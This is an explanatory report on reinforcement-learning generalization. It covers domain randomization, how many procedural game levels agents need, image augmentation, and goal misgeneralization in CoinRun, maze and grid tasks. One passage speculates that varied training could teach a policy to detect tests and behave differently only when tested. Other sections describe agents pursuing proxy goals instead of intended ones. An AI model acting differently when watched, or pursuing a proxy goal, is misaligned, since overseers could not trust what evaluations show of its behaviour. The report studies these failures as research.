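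The team then had the hand solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. A full scramble needed 43 successful steps. Over ten trials, the best policy averaged 26.8 steps and completed the full sequence twice. It had trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. It relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, and it never completed the sequence when cameras had to supply those angles instead.

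The policies with the widest ranges had also trained the longest, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed to this success. In a matched two-week comparison on the cube, policies trained with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 steps and those with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8, a small difference.

The evidence that randomization helped was clearer for the vision network that located the cube. When trained without randomization, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, and the latter is roughly what random guessing would give. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

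OpenAI still tried to make its simulation realistic. Besides starting from measured values, the researchers built a better model of the hand's joints and tendons, which they say improved performance significantly.

### How a policy identifies its environment

Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory so that it could estimate the randomized physics and adapt. The policy cannot observe the puck's friction directly but can infer it from how the puck moves after a push.

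Akkaya and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the Rubik's cube policy by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube over. The policy got faster with practice, settling at about 4 seconds per flip, about 1.6 seconds faster than its first attempt. Training had already ended, so the network's settings were fixed and only its memory could change.

Part of this improvement may have come from the cube settling into a better position in the hand. So the researchers erased only the policy's memory partway through a trial. The next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When they changed the physics instead, flips took longer and failures became more common. When they disabled one of the hand's joints, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined as the policy adapted.

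They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of an episode, but a few seconds later they were right more than 80% of the time. Training had not rewarded the policy for recording the cube's size, but knowing the size helps a hand to grip.

In the block task, policies trained on wider ranges stored more of this information. After 4.8 seconds, the reader's accuracy was 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges and 83% for the one with the widest. The wide-range policies had also trained for longer, which may account for some of the difference.

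These results confirm that varied training can teach a policy to measure a feature instead of ignoring it. If the feature revealed whether the policy was being tested, and some behaviour earned more reward only in tests, the same kind of training could teach the policy to check for a test and use that behaviour only when it detects one.

The robot experiments don't show that this happens. Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy's memory distinguished one simulated cube from another, not whether it distinguished simulation from reality. The Rubik's cube policy stored little about the cube's mass, perhaps because mass made less difference to the task. This suggests that a policy mainly stores what helps it earn reward, so it may store little about a regime cue that doesn't affect reward. But the Rubik's cube policy learned everything it knew from this training, so the result may not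 apply to a system that could already recognize tests.

### The costs of too much variety

A single policy that has to work everywhere usually does less well in any one place than a specialist would. If $J_\mu(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under physics setting $\mu$, then

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\mu[J_\mu(\pi)] \le \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\max_\pi J_\mu(\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the best average performance that one policy can achieve over all the settings. The right side is what a separate specialist for each setting would achieve. The single policy often falls short because it is too cautious. For example, a gripper that can't tell whether an object is slippery has to squeeze every object as if it were slippery. Memory narrows the gap, because the policy can start to behave like the right specialist once it has identified its setting.

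Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found in *Active Domain Randomization* that randomization could produce mediocre policies whose performance varied widely, and they blamed the practice of drawing every setting with equal probability. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) still describes policies trained with randomization as likely to do worse where they are deployed than policies that adapt to that environment.

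Variety also slows training. Akkaya and colleagues trained several block-turning policies from scratch, each with fixed ranges of a different width. Policies with wider ranges took longer to learn, and all the fixed-range policies progressed more slowly than the one whose ranges grew. The researchers suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, because the policy would almost never succeed and so would have nothing to learn from.

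Guided randomization is meant to reduce these drawbacks by choosing the training environments more carefully. OpenAI's version widens the ranges only when the policy performs well enough. Mehta and colleagues instead keep the ranges fixed and choose settings within them. Their method, described in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020), runs the policy in an easier reference environment and in a randomized one, and a second network measures how much the policy's behaviour differs between the two. The program then more often picks settings that produce large differences, since those are the ones the policy hasn't mastered.

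Neither method can vary something the designer left out, such as the drone's glass door. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this point about automatic randomization.

### The indoor training effect

If variety makes learning harder, an agent might do better by practising in a simpler world than the one it will face. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) reports cases where this is true. The name comes from tennis players who learn their strokes indoors, away from the wind.

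The researchers built 60 variants of three Atari games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. To make a game noisy, they added random numbers to the probabilities that decide what happens next, so a Pac-Man ghost could occasionally jump to a square it couldn't normally reach. One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another trained without the noise. The researchers then tested both groups in the noisy game.

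The agents trained without noise often scored higher, including when the researchers changed how the ghosts or the opposing paddle moved instead of adding arbitrary noise. Bono and colleagues show the size of the advantage only in graphs and report a statistical test (p < 0.001). They averaged over 500 agents in each condition, so even a small difference could pass that test. They describe the margin as smaller in some versions of Pong.

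They explain the result by what each group explored during training. They listed every combination of a game situation and an action, and checked which ones each group had tried. Where both groups had tried mostly the same combinations, agents trained in the quiet game tended to do better, perhaps because noise had not obscured the rules while they learned. Where the groups had tried different combinations, agents trained in the noisy game tended to do better. In MIT News, Bono compares this to a player who practises only forehands indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

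The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the paper reports it inconsistently. It gives a positive coefficient of 0.43 for Pac-Man, but under the paper's definitions the coefficient should be negative if the explanation is right. The comparison between groups of games does support the explanation.

The effect probably depends more on how quickly agents learn than on what they could eventually learn. The best possible policy for the noisy game can't do worse there than a policy learned in the quiet game, so agents that train in the noise and still score lower than agents trained in the quiet game have failed to find it. Most of the agents were also very simple and stored a separate value for each situation and action, although the researchers report consistent results with a neural network.

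Noise during training can also help. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained agents with ambiguous user instructions and unreliable feedback from software tools. The agents did better under those conditions and on standard tests without noise. The two studies used very different learners and tasks, so neither gives a general rule about whether to remove noise.

### What roboticists use now

Robotics has since moved towards a mixture of methods, and randomization remains a standard part of it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls it the dominant way to address the gap between simulation and reality, and *World Models* (2026), another survey, calls it the most established remedy for visual differences. But researchers have changed how they choose the ranges to randomize over. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes methods that estimate the best ranges from recordings of real robots.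 This kind of randomization is closer to careful imitation of the real world than to the random checkerboards used in 2017.

Many teams now also combine simulated and real data. *Physical AI* describes a project that trained robots on real demonstrations and simulated data. Some of the simulated scenes were made to resemble the real task, and others were more general. The average success rate across six real tasks rose from 45% to 83%.

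Companies are building tools for the same combination. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variants for training and testing policies. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to learn first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built from real scenes. According to Docca's NVIDIA article *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), researchers now also use simulation to teach robots more delicate tasks, such as aligning gears and connecting cables, where small errors in the simulated physics matter more.

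A newer alternative is the world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. Developers can use one as a simulator without programming the physics by hand. *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a world model called WALL-SS that can simulate up to 60 seconds of a task such as pouring water. Its developers tested several robot policies both in the model and on real robots. Policies that did well in the model often did well in reality too, so the model is useful for choosing which ones to try on expensive hardware.

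However, world models can learn spurious cues of their own. Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so a model can learn that an object always rises when a gripper closes near it. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a benchmark in which seven leading models regularly made this kind of mistake. In one case, a real arm missed a piece of fruit, but the model's video showed the gripper lifting it. A policy trained in such a model could earn reward for closing its gripper near the fruit without learning to hold it, and randomizing the colour of the fruit would not fix that.

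## How many game levels does an agent need before it stops relying on their details?

An agent usually needs several thousand levels, and for some games tens of thousands, before it stops relying on their details. These figures come from video games in which a program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like and test it on levels it has never played. The number needed also depends on the agent's network, and the figures apply only to details that differ from level to level.

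### CoinRun's training levels and test levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, the game with a coin at the far right of every level, to measure how much agents memorize. A single number, the seed, determines everything about a level, including its length and obstacles. They trained an agent on a fixed set of seeds, then stopped its learning and scored it on other seeds. The difference between its success rates on training levels and new ones, called the *generalization gap*, shows how much of its success depended on the particular levels it trained on. An agent that solves 99% of its training levels but only 67% of new ones has a gap of 32 points.

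They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and some on a practically unlimited supply. Every agent practised for 256 million steps. One network had three layers of image processing, and the other, called IMPALA, was deeper. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five training runs:

| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new |
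|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 4,000 training levels, the gap between IMPALA's performance on those levels and on new ones was under 2 points. The three-layer network needed 16,000 levels for a gap that small, and it still solved fewer new levels.

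Jakobi's argument about scores explains why the number of levels matters. An agent given unlimited levels played about 2 million of them. In the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, so it is worth learning that a certain pattern of crates means "jump now". With 16,000 levels, it would play each one only about 125 times, and a trick that works in only one level would add almost nothing to its average score.

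### The number depends on the game

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games. In a CoinRun variant with coins scattered over many platforms, the gap had nearly closed at 6,400 levels, where agents averaged 11.7 points on training levels and 11.4 on new ones. In a game of random mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't fall below one percentage point until 64,000 levels. Agents need memory to do well in both games, so that need alone can't explain why mazes require so many more levels.

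Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

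In Procgen, bigger networks did better on new levels after training on 500, although one might expect them to need more levels because they have more room to memorize them. The researchers made IMPALA two and four times as wide, which gave it roughly 4 and 16 times as many parameters. A basic three-layer network almost completely failed to learn. Jakobi had the same trouble with simpler networks.

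Another Procgen experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. The agents always played the same levels in the same order and had to finish each level before moving on to the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Agents that read the scoreboard

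A generalization gap doesn't show which details an agent relied on. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) looked for these details in an agent trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where it earned reward by moving right. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choices. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner, the clouds and the background textures.

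The timer and the clouds are both spurious cues. Because the game is deterministic, an agent that always plays a level the same way can tell where it is from the time. It can also judge its progress from the clouds, which slide backwards as the character runs forwards.

Saliency maps can be hard to interpret, so Song and colleagues also tested the scoreboard's influence more directly. First they trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Then they trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average scores on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the three-layer network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. Repeated runs differed by about 40 points, so the gain, though small, is probably real. Covering the scoreboard still left other spurious cues, such as the clouds, in view.

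New Sonic levels also have new terrain, which could lower an agent's score for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the picture, Song and colleagues built artificial tasks in which every level works in exactly the same way and only its appearance changes. In the simplest version, the agent observes the true state $s$ twice, in two different codes:

$$o=\begin{pmatrix}W_c\,s\\ W_\theta\,s\end{pmatrix}$$

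The code $W_c$ is the same in every level, like the appearance of the character. The code $W_\theta$ is specific to level $\theta$, like the position of the clouds. Neither code loses any information. If the best action is $Ps$, then on a single level all the policies

$$K_\alpha=\big(\alpha PW_c^{\top},\ (1-\alpha)PW_\theta^{\top}\big)$$

choose it, because $K_\alpha o=\alpha Ps+(1-\alpha)Ps=Ps$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. They all earn the same reward in training. But on a new level, a policy that reads the old level's code gets nonsense from that part of the picture, and only $\alpha=1$ is safe. Song and colleagues proved that in a one-step version of the task, ordinary training from a random start can't remove the level-specific part, so some gap must remain.

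The gap also grew roughly with the square root of the size of the level-specific code. Less irrelevant detail led to less overfitting, which is evidence for stripping an environment down, at least in a task this simple.

These tasks also suggest that IMPALA needed fewer CoinRun levels because it is worse at memorizing them. Song and colleagues gave networks only the level-specific code, so the networks could succeed only by memorizing each level. The three-layer network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, while IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5. The two have similar numbers of parameters (about 600,000 and 622,000), so the difference must come mainly from how their layers are arranged.

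### Corrupting the picture on purpose

The black rectangle worked because somebody had noticed the timer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, tried to corrupt colours and textures in general, without first working out which ones an agent was using. Their procedure adds a layer with random settings in front of the agent's network:

1. Draw new random settings for the extra layer at each round of training.
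2. Pass the game's picture through it, which changes colours and textures but leaves objects where they are.
3. Leave the picture clean about one time in ten, because training only on corrupted pictures can be too hard.
4. Train the agent as usual, with a small penalty if its network represents the clean and corrupted versions of a picture differently.

The corrupted pictures have to keep the objects' outlines and positions, since the agent needs them to play. After training, the agent processes ten corrupted versions of each picture and averages its decisions.

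Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then changed only the background. An ordinary agent's success rate fell from 100% to 34.6%, while an agent trained with the random layer still succeeded 78.1% of the time. In a larger test, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's scenery and characters, then played 1,000 levels with the other half. Agents trained with the random layer succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with *cutout*, an older method that covers random parts of the picture with coloured boxes.

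They also tried the method on a proxy cue in photographs instead of a game. All the dogs in the training pictures were bright and all the cats were dark, and the test pictures reversed this. An ordinary network was right 40.3% of the time, worse than guessing. The random layer raised accuracy to 84.4%, compared with 70.9% for removing the colour. Nobody had to identify brightness as the misleading cue beforehand, but the method only handles cues of colour or texture.

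Simpler corruptions can also help. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, applied standard image augmentations, such as cropping, to three Procgen games. These are some of the average scores on unseen levels after training on 200, with three runs for each figure:

| Corruption | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
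| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Coloured boxes | 3.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Greyscale | 2.1 | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| Random layer | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

Corrupting the images an agent sees can partly replace extra levels. In BigFish, agents trained on 100 levels with cropping scored 5.4, while agents trained on 200 levels without corruption scored 4.3. But no corruption helped in Jumper at 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues think this is because Jumper is difficult due to its changing layouts, and recolouring or cropping an image doesn't vary the layout.

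Cropping both shifts the picture and hides its edges, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately on a simulated walking robot. Shifting the picture gave nearly all the benefit, while hiding its edges gave very little. At least on that task, cropping helped mainly by making position in the picture an unreliable cue rather than by removing information.

### When corruption does harm

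The table shows that the random layer cut BigFish scores by almost three quarters, although the same idea had worked well in CoinRun. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tested Lee and colleagues' method on all 16 Procgen games and found that it lowered the average score on new levels to 78% of an ordinary agent's.

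An obvious explanation is that the corruption removed something the agent needed. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves out colour changes in Procgen games where colour carries meaning. In Plunder, for example, a marker in the corner shows the colour of the ships to sink, and hitting a friendly ship reduces the time left. The paper also leaves out cropping in games where it could make the agent's character hard to find. Flipping a picture causes a different problem because it swaps left and right. If the agent earned its reward by moving right, it learns from the flipped picture to move the wrong way.

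Raileanu and colleagues found that some of the damage came from the usual training method, which compares how likely the new policy is to choose an action with how likely the old one was. The comparison is wrong if only the new policy is given the corrupted picture. They fixed this by doing the normal updates on clean pictures and adding a separate penalty whenever corruption changed the policy's choices or its estimate of future reward. With this change, greyscale and random-layer agents did about as well as ordinary ones or better in three games, including StarPilot. So StarPilot agents didn't need the missing colours, and the low score in the table probably reflects the training method.

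Lee and colleagues tried to make their own method fail by adding good gold coins and bad silver ones to CoinRun. The agent still did well, apparently because the map was fixed and it could learn where the good coins were. They count this as a success, but the agent may have relied on location instead of colour, which would stop working if the coins were moved. A designer who makes one feature unreliable can't be sure that the policy will learn to use the right one instead.

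A designer has to know a game well before hiding part of the screen. Covering the top left corner with a black rectangle would help agents in Sonic, where it would hide a timer they were better off not seeing, but it would hurt them in the original CoinRun. There, the corner held two small squares whose colours showed the character's speed, which an agent looking at one picture at a time needs in order to jump well.

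Even well-chosen corruption reduces an agent's reliance on irrelevant details but doesn't end it. Raileanu and colleagues changed only the background of game scenes and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. On their scale, where 0 means no change, an ordinary agent averaged 0.25 and an agent trained with their best automatic method averaged 0.16.

### Inside and outside the generator

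In these benchmarks, a small gap means that an agent's skill carries over to new levels from the same generator, but the agent may still fail on levels from a different one. IMPALA agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels solved about 80% of new levels in familiar scenery. When Lee and colleagues held back half the scenery for testing, agents trained on 500 levels with cutout solved 39.8%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the drop is large, and the rules of the game were the same in both.

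Adding levels also doesn't show whether an agent relies on a feature that never varies, such as the coin's position at the far right. An agent that has only learned to go right could solve 98% of new levels too, and two million levels can't distinguish it from an agent that has learned to get the coin any better than a hundred can.

These benchmarks also don't test for regime cues. Training and test levels come from the same generator, so nothing on the screen reveals which kind an agent is playing.

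### Language models

Researchers have recently run similar experiments with language models, though they usually count kinds of task instead of levels. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small environments that each generate endless problems of one type and check the answers automatically. The tasks are deliberately artificial. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers without running any code, which nobody needs a language model to do in practice.

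Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. For every model, training on more environments raised scores on the unseen ones. Unlimited problems of a single type weren't enough, which the researchers compare with the Procgen results. Their test is harder than Procgen's in one respect, because its problems come from generators that weren't used in training. Training on all 400 environments improved the scores of a model that had stopped improving by 3.4 percentage points on six standard reasoning benchmarks. Continuing its original training instead added 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing power.

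Results on coding suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. It was also more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten attempts. The two training sets differed in both variety and realism, so we can't tell which difference led to the better results.

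*EnvFactory* (2026) studies agents that use software tools over several turns. Three models improved as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The paper reports diminishing returns because the second increase helped less than the first, but a smaller gain would be expected anyway, since the second increase added only 10 environments and the first added 25.

None of these three studies reports how many environments are needed to close the gap. The studies also measure whether models solve more problems, not whether they rely less on artefacts of their training.

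A count of environments can also mislead if they all work alike. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish adding tasks under one set of rules from adding environments with different rules, such as different available actions or feedback. By their definition, all of CoinRun's levels together are a single environment. They argue that most current training adds tasks or practice under fixed rules, and that agents trained this way often fail when the rules change. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction between adding tasks and adding environments.

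## Does varied training teach the right goal or only the skill?

Varied training reliably teaches the skill, but it teaches the right goal only if some of the variety separates that goal from others that would earn the same reward. Most of the evidence comes from procedurally generated games, where researchers can move one object and leave everything else unchanged.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, far more than this type of network needs to play new levels well, but the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

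They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They measured how often an agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. The results appear only in a graph, without exact percentages. Agents reached the end without the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and less often still when the share was larger.

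A little arithmetic shows why 2% can matter more than 100,000 layouts. Suppose a fraction $q$ of training levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that always goes right bumps into the coin by accident in a fraction $b$ of those. If it plays as well as an agent that goes for the coin, and neither ever dies, its average reward is lower by

$$10\,q\,(1-b)$$

At $q=0.02$ the difference is at most 0.2 points out of 10, which was evidently enough. If the coin never moves, $q$ and the difference are both zero, however many layouts the agent plays.

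In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent also ran to the end of the level, and earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere in the level.

### Cheese, gems and keys

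Langosco and colleagues found a case that was harder to fix in a maze game, where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region around the corner during training. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

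The likely reason is that going to the corner remained a good plan. A mouse that goes there first and then looks around for cheese loses very little if the cheese is always nearby, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs straight to the end can miss the coin. So a feature has to move in a way that makes an agent lose a lot of reward by following the proxy, and moving it often isn't enough to ensure that.

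In another version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the agent usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). That is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. The reward had never distinguished "yellow" from "line", so the choice came from the network and the training algorithm.

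Results conflict on which feature a network will prefer, so the preference is hard to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered them pairs of objects they had not encountered together. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the gem result, although both studies used similar image-processing networks.

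In the last of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting keys was a proxy for this goal but never matched it perfectly. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen.

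### Apples, shields and monsters

An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that an agent can fail to learn the right goal even when its experience contains enough information to identify it. Their agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. A shield is worth no points, but if a monster hits an agent that is carrying one, the shield and the monster both disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples once the monsters are gone.

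The researchers trained agents on episodes of three lengths, with ten training runs for each. They dropped the best and worst run at each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. They report the results as curves, which show the following:

| Training episodes | Monsters in training | Behaviour in 200-step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | Almost always present | More shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, even after the monsters are gone |
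| 100 steps | Sometimes all gone | Nearly identical to the 200-step agents |
| 200 steps | Sometimes all gone | Once the monsters are gone, shields only about as often as an agent moving at random |

The 25-step agents had earned points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield, so their experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But an agent that pursued shields for their own sake still did well during those 25 steps, so training put little pressure on it to change. The agents' behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and pure shield hoarding.

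Longer episodes fixed the problem without adding any new objects, scenery or rules. They added one situation, a grid with no monsters left.

### Two examples from outside simple games

Shah and colleagues designed the monster game to produce a wrong goal, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. They also describe an unplanned case, in which an agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, often alongside a bot that did. Training varied the worlds through automatic domain randomization, the technique OpenAI used for its robot hand, but the bot was always reliable. When the researchers substituted a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could see its reward falling throughout.

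Another example, which involves no reinforcement learning, comes from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $j+o-6$ by first asking the user for the value of each unknown. The letters and numbers varied, but every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The researchers had instructed it to give the answer when it knew all the values, but every example had begun with a question.

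### Irrelevant and decisive variety

Varied training guards against a given wrong goal only if that goal earns less reward than the intended one in some of the variants. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position meets this condition, but varying the layouts and colours does not.

Variety that doesn't teach an agent the right goal can still be essential to teaching it the skill. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized its training levels fails in new ones. Designers who randomize everything except the feature that distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one may therefore get an agent that can pursue the wrong goal in more places.

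More variety can even strengthen a proxy if it is tied to the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. They write $u$ for the features that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ for those that shouldn't, such as the camera's position. A robot can use $v$ as a shortcut unless the two are independent in the training data:

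$$p(u,v)=p(u)\,p(v)$$

In one simulated experiment, researchers raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. The success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero, because the camera position now revealed exactly which task to do.

They also filmed demonstrations on a real robot arm with two cameras, using one camera only for one instruction and the other only for a different one. The trained robot tended to ignore the instruction and choose its task by which camera was in use, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials when the researchers swapped the pairings. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. This worked without filming either original object from the other camera, so varied training can rule out a false cue without covering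 every combination.

All these repairs depended on somebody knowing what to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this a core difficulty. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic on a user who always met her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange what she prefers, and its designers would hardly have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

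Another AI system may be able to help with the guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 recordings of a partly trained maze agent and asked how the training setup might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its location. This is encouraging, but the maze result was already public, so GPT-4 may have read about it. It also listed other possible flaws, which the researchers set aside but a designer who didn't already know the answer would have to check.

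The researchers assumed that they could not take the obvious next step of moving the cheese in training. Instead, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of recordings from mazes with the cheese in random places, and used its preferences to build a new reward for the last third of training, which still took place in the original mazes. This improved the agent's behaviour for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. It didn't help at size 1, because the cheese was always in the same place in the original mazes, so even a better reward could not distinguish seeking the cheese from going to that place.

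### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal. It may just have a habit of pressing "right" and jumping when something is in the way, and calling that habit a goal makes the agent sound more like a mind than it is.

Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals in terms of behaviour. By their definition, goal misgeneralization has occurred if three things are true in the new situation:

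1. The model is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well.
2. Its behaviour doesn't accomplish the intended task.
3. Its behaviour does accomplish some other task well, and that task was also consistent with its behaviour in training.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything, but it does exclude a model that simply stops acting competently. When the researchers turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability. By that standard, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a doubtful example of an agent that learned the wrong goal, because the agent gets stuck when its target or the lava around it moves.

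Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction mathematical. They compare two explanations of a recorded sequence of states and actions, $\tau$. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward $R$. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule $d$ without regard to any reward:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

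The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. A policy has the wrong goal if it earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a path straight to the target's old location came from an agent, and a 7% probability for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. But the researchers had generated these paths with a program. They didn't apply the method to the trained agents that prompted the definition, because the calculation is impractical for anything as complex as CoinRun.

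A simpler test in CoinRun used a permeable end wall to distinguish between two plausible proxies, "go right" and "go to the end wall." The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so a single training run had produced two different proxies. This doesn't fit the idea of a single goal very well, and continuing right after the level has ended looks rather like a habit.

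Researchers can also check whether an agent that fails at the intended task succeeds at the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both. It also studies how wrong goals persist when situations that distinguish them from the intended goal are rare.

The maze agent seems to rely less on habit. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 corner region. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, and it was more likely to go for nearby cheese, as one would expect if it had learned to head for the corner and look for cheese on the way.

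The researchers also found 11 channels, or sets of values inside the network, that tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced those values with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of 32,768 values could send the agent to some, but not all, spots without cheese. A forum post, *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy*, found channels nearer the network's output that indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside its usual region, these channels often pointed to the old corner. So the agent had learned part of the intended goal, but something else competed with it.

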